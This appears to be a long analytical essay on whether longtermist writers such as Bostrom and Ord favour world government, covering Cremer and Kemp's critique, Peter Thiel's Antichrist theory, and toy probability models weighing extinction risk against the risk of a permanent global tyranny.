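Cremer and Kemp correctly report that "global governance" in Bostrom's 2019 paper could mean a world government, a dominant state or very strong cooperation between states. They then call surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution", although he gave no overall judgement. They also write as though he thought every black ball would require worldwide surveillance, but in his policy box he said this only about inventions that make mass destruction easy. Their reading does not show that Bostrom recommends a world government.

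Cremer and Kemp rely more on the claim that others could easily misuse the approach. They say most people who take it do not intend to justify terrible acts, and compare them to Marx, who did not mean communism to justify a brutal dictatorship. Governments often use emergencies to reassert their authority, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex", and human extinction would be the greatest emergency.

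Their examples come mostly from the United States. It adopted the Patriot Act, with its wide powers of detention and surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nuclear weapons led to much greater military secrecy and gave one person, the president, the power to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. (That last result may not be causal, since governments that are bad at helping people may also be quick to declare emergencies.)

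The examples make it plausible that leaders would exploit a fear of extinction. But Americans in these cases were reacting to an actual attack and an actual bomb, and their government recognized the danger without philosophers' arguments. The new powers were also all national. Fear of nuclear war strengthened the American presidency, while the Baruch plan for international control of the bomb failed. Cremer and Kemp's history is therefore better evidence that talk of extinction could help an autocrat at home than that it could help create a world government.

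There is less evidence about the effects of the writings themselves. Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risk, that the British prime minister Boris Johnson cited Ord, and that a think tank passes the field's advice to the British government. These examples show that writers in the field have access to powerful people, but not that any official supported a stronger global authority because of what they wrote. A government paper that cited Bostrom to justify mass surveillance would be much better evidence. Researchers could also test the effect by having some officials read only his policy box and others read it together with his disclaimers, then asking both groups how much surveillance they would accept.

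In an online argument among effective altruists about Cremer and Kemp's criticism, one participant called their reading of Bostrom's 2019 paper very uncharitable because it passed over his caveats. Another replied that his intentions did not matter, only how readers understood him. The paper had appeared in a policy journal, and a popular version of it ended with Bostrom's advice to people who could influence policing or global governance. A third thought such a text could be philosophy, with the freedom to speculate, or policy advice, with a duty to guard against misuse, but not both.

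The third participant's point is a reasonable criticism of how Bostrom presented the argument, though it does not change what he recommended.

### Assemblies and bans

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from the question of what kind of future would be good. They also want surveys of what people hope for, a more varied group of researchers, and assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the options. Ordinary citizens would have to approve policies meant to reduce risk, because they would bear the consequences.

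One of Cremer and Kemp's reasons is that a diverse group can judge better than a small group of experts. A simple model of voting shows when this works. Suppose that 101 citizens vote on whether a policy is safe, and that each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 84% of the time, more often than a single expert who is right 70% of the time. But if, for example, a frightening and misleading campaign makes each citizen right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. The group's advantage depends on how well informed the citizens are, which is why Cremer and Kemp want discussion as well as voting.

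Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a safeguard against extreme measures, because voters are unlikely to accept a catastrophe that could kill them and democracies seldom have famines. The Patriot Act is an awkward example for this argument, because an elected legislature passed it. They could reply that the legislature acted after six weeks of fear, without careful discussion, but the emergencies that concern them may not allow more time.

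A vote could also lead to a world government. If a citizens' assembly studied the question for a year and asked for one, Cremer and Kemp could no longer object that a small group had made the decision. They could still doubt that surveillance and central control would work. They find little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and point out that armies, large companies and powerful states are the main creators of dangerous technology and often run the surveillance as well.

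Cremer and Kemp want people to take bans and moratoriums seriously. After the United States used weather modification in the Vietnam War, states agreed in a 1976 convention to ban hostile uses of it, and the ban seems to have restricted further research. This didn't require a world government, but few states may have wanted to make rain over an enemy's roads badly enough to cheat. A ban on a weapon that could win a war would raise Bostrom's treaty problem again, because somebody would have to be strong enough to stop a state from cheating. Cremer and Kemp say who should decide on a ban, but they don't say who would enforce it against a great power.

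### Analysis and endorsement

Defenders often reply to critics like Torres that analysing an option is different from endorsing it. Philosophers who discuss whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley do not want to push anyone. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* likewise says Torres's main argument rests on wild thought experiments and what they might imply. “TESCREAL” is Torres's label for a group of movements that includes longtermism. Torres answers that longtermists do more than analyse, because they set out to change the world and some of its most powerful people listen to them.

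Both sides have a point, but about different charges. An author who only analyses world government has not recommended it, however influential the analysis becomes. Yet premises have the same implications whether or not their author endorses them, and an analysis can help an autocrat as much as a manifesto can. Bostrom's 2019 paper also goes a little beyond analysis by offering a pro tanto reason. More recently, longtermists have often recommended ways to prevent permanent rule. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, for example, recommends preventing autocracy after AGI arrives and making any new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary.

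The philosopher Alice Crary attacks longtermism more broadly in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023). She writes that even longtermists who oppose extreme measures offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against the reasoning of dictators. She does not discuss world government, and she mentions Bostrom's 2019 paper only in a footnote.

Torres claimed that longtermists are committed to the kind of mass surveillance that Bostrom explored. Belfield replies that longtermists can reject Bostrom's view of where the danger comes from, without disputing his logic. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change come mostly from armies and large companies, and Belfield expects the same of new biotechnology and advanced AI. Watching every citizen would therefore reduce the risk only slightly, and its drawbacks would outweigh that benefit.

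This is a strong reply about surveillance, but it makes the question of global authority harder to avoid. If states are the main danger, something has to restrain them. Belfield has arms control in mind, which leaves states independent but has the same enforcement problem as a ban.

### Security or an optimized future

In another discussion, effective altruists considered Bostrom's motives. One participant had the impression, partly from the 2005 note on singletons, that he sympathised with the idea of a single government that would one day control everything important so that it could be perfectly optimized. A second thought his sympathy had more to do with existential security. A world government could, at least in theory, suppress dangerous individuals and prevent the coordination failures he describes in the 2019 paper.

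Nearly all the reasons Bostrom gives in his 2019 work concern preventing devastation, which supports the second participant's reading. His earlier work is more mixed. He worried about arms races because of the threat to survival, but about evolution and the space race because of their effect on how good the future would be. The phrase "perfectly optimized" still overstates his view, because he allows for a singleton that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone.

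The two motives are also harder to separate than the exchange suggests. The 2013 definition of existential security that Cremer and Kemp criticise requires humanity to eventually reach technological maturity as well as survive. If everyone decided to live simply on Earth for ever, a singleton that aimed at security in this sense would have to intervene, while one that aimed only to prevent extinction could leave them alone.

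The first participant accepted the correction but thought it might make the view more dangerous. Most people would laugh at somebody who demanded extreme measures to fill the galaxy with pleasure, but they would listen to somebody who said everyone might die without those measures. Thiel has the same suspicion about warnings of Armageddon.

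## Peter Thiel's reading: existential risk as the route to a one-world state

Thiel has built that suspicion into a theory of how a world tyranny could begin. Fear of catastrophe makes people demand "peace and safety". To get it, they give power to a single world authority, which becomes totalitarian and ends scientific progress. He takes his vocabulary from Christian prophecy:

- The Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel allows that this could be a person, a recurring type of ruler or a system such as communism.
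- Armageddon is the final battle in the Book of Revelation. Thiel uses the word for any catastrophe that could destroy the world, such as a nuclear war.
- The katechon, from the Greek for "that which withholds", is whatever holds the Antichrist back.

### From fear to a one-world state

Thiel laid out the full argument in a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024. He began with two works of fiction from the early twentieth century, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man comes to rule the world by giving hypnotic speeches, but neither author makes his rise convincing. Thiel thinks a convincing explanation became available only after 1945, when people began to fear weapons that could end civilization. A would-be ruler could then win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it.

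The interviewer, Peter Robinson, showed a clip from *One World or None*, a 1946 film about atomic energy. Thiel objected that this slogan makes one world seem like the only answer, since nobody would choose "none". He considers "Antichrist or Armageddon?" the same question but prefers that wording, because both answers sound bad and people will look for a third.

Thiel expected a world state to be totalitarian for several reasons. It would have no rival to check its power, and it would be like an East Germany that no one could escape. (Bostrom's 2005 note makes much the same point about a bad singleton.) If controlling weapons or the climate took priority over everything else, the central authority would have to make the decisions, and local governments would keep little power. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, it would have to watch everybody. If it also ended economic growth,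 people could gain only at one another's expense, which Thiel expects would make politics nastier and more autocratic. The economist Bryan Caplan had made a similar secular argument years earlier.

Thiel would worry about both dangers, but far more about the world state, "because no one's worried about it". A lack of worry about a danger is a poor guide to its size, and the people he criticises do worry about a world state. Bostrom's 2019 paper warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", and Ord opposes a world state partly because it might become a permanent tyranny.

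Thiel's third way is vague. He wants to keep trade and technology but have sceptics negotiate the treaties, because he thinks people who believe in free trade neglect the details. For dangerous weapons, this would mean a narrow agreement drafted by people who feared world government, which is close to Ord's "bare minimum" of binding constraints. But Thiel does not say who would enforce it.

### The lectures and the essays

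In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco, and several news organisations obtained recordings or transcripts. According to Reason, he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government as a way to stop science. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that the legionnaires do not know whom they are serving, and that they help to build treaties and agencies that a later tyrant could take over.

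Thiel believes that some of this machinery already exists. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* published extracts in which he lists tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complains that it has become hard to hide one's money. This is weak support for his theory, because governments built much of that system to collect taxes, not to prevent the end of the world. He also notes that the United States has not joined the international standard for reporting bank accounts, so at least one powerful state has been able to refuse.

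Thiel regards the United States as the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. A country strong enough to prevent a world state might also be strong enough to become one. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel and others, considers this view one of Thiel's deepest points and writes that many empires began by defending pluralism and ended by destroying it.

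Thiel and Sam Wolfe published the theory in First Things in November 2025, under the title *Voyages to the End of the World*. They trace the Antichrist through four works of fiction, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* to the Japanese comic *One Piece*, and do not mention Bostrom. Their clearest example of rule through fear is Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion and kills millions of people in New York. The United States and the Soviet Union then form a world government to protect the planet. In *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses lost technology.

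Stories like these can help readers imagine a mechanism, but they are not evidence that it works. The essay's historical evidence comes mostly from the first two decades of the nuclear age. Thiel and Wolfe write that after the atomic bomb "the world sought the means to end science", but none of the people they quote asks for an end to science. The narrator of the 1946 film wants the United Nations to control atomic energy, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wants a world government to prevent atomic war. President John F. Kennedy, in a 1963 speech less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, hopes for an international system that could settle disputes and make disarmament possible. The fear of those years also did not lead to a world state.

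Thiel lectured in Rome in March 2026, and his second essay with Wolfe, "The Pope and the Antichrist", followed in July. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces a long extract, in which Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living at the end of time but seldom admitted it. They think Benedict suspected a fellow theologian, Hans Küng, of being the Antichrist or something like it. Küng had promoted a "world ethos" that all religions could share, and hoped that dialogue between religions would bring peace between nations.

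Küng's project had no army, police or courts, so the essay extends the theory from people who want a world authority to people who want worldwide agreement. That makes the theory harder to test, because almost any appeal for peace could count as a sign of the Antichrist. Lichtenberg also mentions reports that Thiel has applied the argument to the current pope, Leo XIV, whose openness to regulating AI would make him another unwitting helper.

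### Checking the words against the paper

In the Hoover interview, Robinson read out a sentence that he attributed to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In his version, effective global governance is required to solve problems of international coordination, "challenges such as nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". The sentence is in the paper, but without that list. Robinson also left out the word "reliably" where Bostrom wrote that effective global governance is needed "to reliably solve" such problems.

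The missing word matters because states sometimes solve these problems without a global authority, as they did with the ozone layer. Bostrom claims that nobody can count on this. The added list also blurs the distinction between attacks by states and dangers from individuals. Bostrom's sentence ends a passage about states with strong incentives to attack. If the danger is one person making a pathogen, he relies mainly on policing within each country, and global governance is needed only if some countries refuse to do it. On the five-step scale, the sentence is a conditional claim about what a reliable solution would require.

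Thiel then gave his own summary of "the Bostrom argument", which is partly accurate. He said that a world authority would have to monitor every keystroke. This has a basis in Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. The authorities could see whatever people typed, so they would not need to break anyone's encryption. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He offers it as a picture of very intensive surveillance, not as a plan.

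Thiel was wrong to add that Bostrom wants to force people "to not have too diverse a set of views". The paper treats the diversity of human motives as one source of danger and considers whether it would help to change motives such as wanting to destroy a city. Bostrom thinks this would achieve little, because if a technology lets one person kill billions, halving the number of people who want to do so still leaves too many. He guesses that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He also lists pressure on people with unpopular beliefs among the dangers of surveillance.

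The phrase "to stop science" nearly reverses the paper's argument. Bostrom rejects a general halt to research. He argues that strong policing and global governance would stabilise the world against most dangerous inventions, "making it safe to continue scientific and technological development".

Thiel could fairly say that Bostrom wants to stop *some* science. Bostrom advises researchers not to work on biological weapons or on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it. Thiel's phrase suits Yudkowsky somewhat better, who campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. AI is still only one technology, though Thiel has said that there would be hardly any progress without it.

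Thiel could reply that regulators who start with a few dangerous subjects tend to add more. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that American drug and nuclear regulators in effect govern the whole world because other countries defer to them, so an inventor with a new reactor design could not simply build it in Argentina. If he is right, regulators can hold back a technology everywhere without a world government, and preventing a world government would not be enough to protect science.

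### Powers that outlast the fear

Thiel's better argument, which doesn't depend on quoting anyone, is that frightened people give institutions new powers, and the institutions may keep those powers after the danger has passed. *Reason* compares his theory with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during crises and never shrank all the way back.

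The problem would be worse for a world authority, which would have no neighbours to restrain it. Suppose that it receives emergency powers in ten separate crises, and that each time there is a 90% chance that it gives them all back. The chance that it does so every time is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so it probably keeps some of them at least once. Better design could help a great deal. If a divided command and a fixed expiry date raised the chance to 99% each time, the authority would return its powers in all ten crises about 90% of the time. But nobody has tested such safeguards on an institution with no equals.

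Bostrom agrees with much of this. He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance system would be "difficult to dismantle" and a potent tool in the wrong hands. But he draws the opposite conclusion about timing, because governments that build the system carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that others would build in a panic. He writes that even a higher overall risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting" for the protection.

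Thiel's reasoning suggests that building early would only give a tyrant the tools sooner. Whether he or Bostrom is right depends on how likely a severe crisis is and whether safeguards built in calm times would survive it. Neither gives numbers for this. Bostrom's willingness to consider the exchange is better evidence for Thiel's case than the sentence that Robinson read out.

Forecasts may also help bring about what they predict. A government that believed Bostrom's singleton hypothesis might race to become the singleton, or join a rising power early to get good terms, much as Wendt advised the United States to do. Other governments would then have more reason to expect a singleton and less reason to resist. But a forecast can give people time to organise against the outcome. Thiel offers no example of a government that moved towards world rule because of such a forecast.

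In the second essay, Thiel and Wolfe suggest that Benedict may have kept quiet about the end of the world for fear that his prophecies would be self-fulfilling. The same worry applies to Thiel's own predictions. If he persuades governments that every worldwide agreement leads to tyranny, they may refuse even narrow ones, such as inspections of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. A disaster that the inspections would have prevented could then create the panic that, on his theory, the Antichrist would exploit.

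### Replies from effective altruists and the press

Thiel told Robinson that the Antichrist would probably appear as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even "as an effective altruist". One member of that movement has restated his argument without the theology. In this version, totalitarian governments often gain power by promising protection from a great threat, so people should be suspicious of anyone who demands sacrifices to counter a threat that is not really so great. Thiel thinks AI safety campaigners fit this description.

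This version of the argument depends on how dangerous AI is. Thiel takes some of the fears seriously, but in 2025 he compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will see the same warnings as ordinary prudence. An honest scientist and an aspiring tyrant might describe a real danger in identical words, so people can't tell them apart by their words alone and have to study the danger first.

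The same effective altruist questioned Thiel's use of the Bible. Thiel treats "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, as the Antichrist's slogan. The verse is usually interpreted to mean that people will be saying these words when sudden destruction comes. On that reading it is about complacency, and campaigners who warn of disaster are doing the opposite. Yudkowsky told the *Washington Post*, as The Nerd Reich reports, that authorities in several denominations did not consider Thiel's view of AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief. These replies weaken Thiel's use of prophecy but do not affect his secular argument about emergency powers.

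A sympathetic commenter in the same discussion thought some of Thiel's broader criticisms had merit but was often disappointed that he attacks the movement's mood and political leanings instead of its technical arguments. Another commenter denied that effective altruists had ignored the danger of lasting totalitarianism and pointed to their long-standing attention to China.

Journalists have concentrated on Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, and that the accusation ends any debate about whether a particular rule is well designed. Gizmodo points out that Thiel once funded Yudkowsky. Thiel's financial interest is a good reason to check his evidence, and his evidence about Bostrom is weak. But the interest doesn't make the argument about emergency powers wrong, and Cremer and Kemp make the same argument from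 the opposite political side without such an interest.

The objection about surveillance is more serious because it uses Thiel's own reasoning. Palantir analyses data for governments, and Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist could use its technology. Thiel partly conceded the point in the San Francisco lectures, saying that companies such as PayPal and Palantir try to offer alternatives and "get partially co-opted", but that they would never simply be in step with Washington.

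Thiel could defend Palantir as a supplier to the katechon, since the United States may need good intelligence to resist a world state. But he also thinks the United States could become the world state, and it would then already have the tools to watch its subjects. He considers his "legionnaires" dangerous because a tyrant could take over what they build with good intentions, and the same is true of Palantir's software. An agency that only inspected data centres would be much less useful to a tyrant.

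## How the authors separate a benign singleton from a totalitarian one

If a tyrant can take over a surveillance network built with good intentions, a tyrant might also take over a singleton. Nobody could sensibly want a singleton without some reason to think it would start out good and stay good. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". He, Ord and the economist Bryan Caplan have all described bad singletons in some detail, but have written much less about what would stop a good one from turning bad.

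### What makes a singleton bad

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes two kinds of world government. He puts a "misguided world government" among the "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops far beyond its present form. For instance, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world and use surveillance or mind control to prevent any uprising. He puts a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among the "shrieks", in which a far more advanced humanity emerges but realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. A small group could create such a regime by choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. He thought a crunch much less likely than sudden extinction, but gave the shrieks a substantial probability.

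Both kinds are on the list because they would destroy potential, whether or not they were cruel. Even a mild and popular world government would qualify if it permanently ended technological progress. Bostrom's example of the first kind is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state breeds, conditions and drugs people until most of them are content. He therefore separates good singletons from bad ones differently from how most people separate free states from totalitarian ones. Cremer and Kemp, who doubt that a lack of technological progress is a catastrophe, would object to Huxley's state for other reasons.

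In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, he distinguishes three types by who wants them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual example of an enforced dystopia. An undesired dystopia needs no ruler, since competition could force everybody into a life of drudgery. Elections may not be enough to keep a singleton good, because voters might choose a desired dystopia.

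A dystopia also doesn't have to last for ever to count as an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes a passage in which Ord asks whether humanity would still have its chance of a worthy future once the regime ended. If it would, the regime was "a dark age in our story" and not an existential catastrophe, even if it lasted a thousand years.

### The loss of outside checks

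Bostrom wrote in 2005 that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", because no other states remain to compete with it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it an example. In 2019, he called a world government a "single point of failure", because a captured regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

Caplan's main argument against world government is that it would remove these checks. By October 2005, the same year as Bostrom's note on singletons, Bostrom and Ćirković had asked him to write about totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book they were editing. He published his main points on the economics site Econlib (Caplan 2005), and the chapter appeared as *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008).

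Caplan starts by noting that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich survived less than thirteen years before other countries defeated it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

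Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders believe in it as firmly as he did. As long as the regime has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from those rivals or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn demoralises them. A world government would have no rivals to learn from or fall behind. Caplan therefore concludes that, politically, "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government". He thinks the great technological danger is anything that makes succession easier.

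North Korea is a partial counterexample to Caplan's argument. Its rulers have passed power from father to son twice, despite a rich democracy just across the border. But the country has fallen far behind South Korea, as the argument predicts for a regime that keeps outside influences away from the next generation.

AI might solve the succession problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a dictator could order an AI system to pursue his goals after his death, give it control of the army and the police, and use digital error correction to stop the goals from drifting. The loyal AI workforce that Davidson and colleagues fear would remove another check on a ruler, his need for other people's cooperation. In a note to his 2019 paper, Bostrom observes that a ruler who killed much of the population today would provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but that AI police and robot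 workers could remove both deterrents. He also thinks they would weaken the motive for mass killing. The police could keep the ruler in power without it, and an automated economy could give everybody a good life for a small share of its income, though his subjects would be no freer.

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for at least another thousand, at 5%. 80,000 Hours reached a figure for roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. It gave a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody then attempts it and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%, which looks much lower than Caplan's 5%. But if his risk is the same in each of the ten centuries, it comes to

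1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.005

or 0.5% per century, less than double the other estimate. Both are guesses, and 80,000 Hours has in mind regimes that could last much longer than a thousand years.

### The marks of a good singleton

Bostrom describes a good singleton in parts across three texts. In 2004, he wrote that a singleton could be minimal and still leave room for novelty and experiment, because it could step in later if something threatened its constitution. In 2005, he again allowed for a minimal role, as well as elected control, and suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep "an internal ecology of different societies", so that one mistake would not ruin all of them.

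The 2019 paper adds two safeguards. Bostrom argues only for the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. He also describes a surveillance system that works only if several independent parties consent, and that shows officials no more than they need to see. In one version, software that detects something suspicious sends the footage, with identities hidden, to a hundred randomly chosen citizens. The authorities see it in full only if at least ten of the citizens vote to investigate.

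Of these marks, internal diversity would do the most to replace the outside checks. If regions had different laws and people could move between them, a badly run region would lose residents and could copy its more successful neighbours. The centre could depose a regional tyrant, as a foreign army might now. But competition between regions would restrain only the regions. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people could not "vote with their feet" against the world government itself, and regions could differ only as long as it let them.

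A minimal scope restricts what an authority does but not necessarily what it could do. An authority that can force any state to give up nuclear weapons can probably also force a state to change its laws on speech or religion. Similarly, police who can reliably stop an act that 99% of people condemn can usually stop one that most people enjoy. The vote of a hundred citizens restricts the system more effectively, as long as whoever runs the software cannot skip it.

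Elections let people remove a ruler they hate, but they offer little protection to a minority that the majority wants to suppress, or to a population that votes for the kind of drugs Huxley described in *Brave New World*. How much room there is for experiment depends on who decides when an experiment has become dangerous. In 2004, Bostrom wrote that a stable singleton must be regulated so that "no internal challenges to its constitution could arise". Taken literally, this would rule out even a peaceful campaign to abolish it. Germany's constitution goes some way in that direction by letting a court ban parties that try to destroy democracy, but Germans who think the court has abused its power can move to another country, whereas a singleton would leave no country outside its control.

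### How a good singleton could turn bad

The same technologies would make a good singleton stable and a bad one permanent. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom says a misguided world government could use surveillance and mind control to put down every uprising. In 2005, he cites both again to explain how any singleton might become "perpetually stable".

A defender could reply that stability also protects good institutions. If the constitution guarantees elections and free speech, the machinery that defeats every challenge to it will also defeat a would-be dictator. This reply is good if the dictator attacks from outside, but weaker if he runs the machinery, because officials who control the cameras and drones can ignore the constitution without changing its wording. Bostrom accepts that somebody could subvert a well-intentioned surveillance project while building it, and that design flaws might appear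 only after years of normal operation.

Over long periods, even a small chance of capture matters if nobody can reverse it. Suppose that each independent state has a 10% chance per century of turning tyrannical, and that the outside checks give each tyranny a 30% chance per century of ending. The share of free states, *g*, settles where as many states lose their freedom as regain it:

0.10*g* = 0.30(1 − *g*)

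so *g* is 75%. Now suppose that a singleton has only a 1% chance per century of turning tyrannical but can never recover. Its chance of still being free after *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 75% after 29 centuries and is about 37% after 100. It does better than the independent states at first and worse later, although it is ten times less likely to go wrong in any one century. If a tyrannical singleton had a 5% chance per century of recovering, its long-run chance of being free would be about 83%. A way back would therefore be worth a great deal, even one that seldom worked.

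The comparison leaves out the main reason for wanting a singleton, which is that independent states might destroy one another before the 29 centuries are over.

### Weighing extinction against tyranny

A simple inequality can include both dangers. Let *p* be the chance of extinction over some period without a singleton, and *q* the chance with one. Let *t* be the added chance that the singleton becomes a permanent tyranny, if extinction does not come first, and let *c* be how bad that tyranny would be compared with extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is *p* without the singleton and *q* + (1 − *q*)*tc* with it. The singleton lowers the expected loss only if

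*p* > *q* + (1 − *q*)*tc*

Take *p* = 0.17, *q* = 0.05 and *c* = 1, so that permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction. If *t* is 0.10, the right-hand side is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

and the singleton passes. If *t* is 0.15, the right-hand side is about 0.193 and the singleton fails. The two sides are equal when *t* is about 0.126.

These figures are invented. The value of *p* is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for existential risk this century, but his estimate already includes some risk of an unrecoverable dystopia, and a singleton might not reduce some of the other risks it covers. Nobody has measured *t*, and the answer changes between values too close for anyone to tell apart. Ilya Somin builds on Caplan's argument on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He guesses that the chance of a world government becoming totalitarian within a century or two is "far less than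 50%", which fits both 10% and 15%.

Caplan's 5% doesn't settle the matter either, because it is the chance that a totalitarian world government arises at all. Suppose that one could arise only from a world government that began as something better. If the chance of a world government forming is 50%, his 5% implies a 10% chance that it would turn totalitarian, and the singleton in the example passes. If the chance of one forming is one in three, the implied chance is 15%, and the singleton fails. His estimate also covers a thousand years, while *p*, *q* and *t* must all refer to the same period.

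The value of *c* depends partly on how long the tyranny lasts. 80,000 Hours considers stable totalitarianism as bad as extinction or worse. But if half of all such regimes eventually ended and left humanity's prospects intact, someone who cared only about the very long term would set *c* at about 0.5 and could accept a *t* of up to 25%. People who expected to live under the regime would have reason to set *c* much higher.

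Caplan opposes world government partly because he thinks *p* is small. After reading the whole volume, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat that gave him pause. If *p* were 1%, a singleton that removed all of it would still fail unless *t* were below 1%. In his chapter, he worries that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He argues from history that few problems were as intolerable as people thought at the time, and that countries that did nothing in particular about poverty often grew rich while those that waged total war on it often starved.

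The lesson holds better for poverty than for extinction, since a country can recover from a bad economic policy, and people can look back only on dangers they survived. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk from the same year, argued the opposite side. He had favoured world government since 1978 and saw a strong libertarian bias among people who study catastrophic risk. He told a speaker who had called the risks of government severe that "there are also risks of anarchy". The inequality depends on both risks, so neither Hughes nor Caplan can settle it by naming only one.

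The formula also leaves a good deal out. It ignores the danger of creating the singleton. If the attempt had a 3% chance of starting a war that killed everyone, the expected loss in the successful example would rise from 0.145 to

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.145 ≈ 0.171

and the advantage would disappear. It gives no weight to oppression that eventually ends, or to benefits such as fewer ordinary wars. It treats *q* and *t* as separate numbers, although the powers that lower the first tend to raise the second. And it compares the singleton only with having no new authority, when a weaker authority might do better than either.

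### Limited, removable or divided authority

*Federal* supporters of world government have proposed weaker authorities for this reason. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* concedes that a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would carry an unacceptable risk of turning into a totalitarian tyranny, but argues that this does not rule out a limited world government. Suppose that a limited authority reduced the risk of extinction from 17% to only 12%, but had just a 1% chance of becoming a tyranny. The expected loss would be

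0.12 + 0.88 × 0.01 ≈ 0.129

which is better than the 0.145 of the stronger singleton, even though the limited authority prevents less than half as much of the risk.

In a more dangerous world the result can change. If the risk were 50% without any authority, 40% with the limited authority and 10% with the singleton, the expected losses would be about 0.41 with the limited authority and 0.19 with the singleton. Bostrom describes this kind of world in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. This explains why he and Caplan can agree about the danger of tyranny and still tend toward different conclusions.

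A limited authority may not stay limited. An article for FEE, an American free-market foundation, points out that central power grew greatly in the United States, Canada and Australia despite their federal constitutions, and that constitutional safeguards often fail in a crisis. All three countries are still democracies, so a growing central government does not always become a tyranny. But they had other countries around them, and a world federation would not. A lack of equipment would be a firmer limit than a written rule. An inspectorate that could detect enriched uranium but had no army and no cameras in people's homes would need years to become a police state, and member states would have time to notice.

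Such an inspectorate would not be a singleton, because a powerful member could defy it. If its members kept enough weapons to resist it, they would also have enough to fight one another. The power to overrule everybody creates both the danger of a singleton and the security that only a singleton can offer.

A singleton can have rulers whom voters can remove. Voters in a world republic could dismiss the government at every election without threatening the republic, just as a change of president does not dissolve the United States. But a singleton cannot give its members the power to dissolve it or leave with their own armies, because by definition it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. People would need that power if the rulers ever cancelled an election.

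In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom suggests that people who enhance their own minds could make "safety pacts". Before the change, they would give trusted friends, or an unaltered copy of themselves, the power to reverse it within a set time if it had made them worse. He proposes this for individuals, but a similar safeguard might help in a world constitution, such as an independent council able to restore the original rules after a bad amendment. The council would need enough force to overrule the government, and someone would have to keep the council itself honest.

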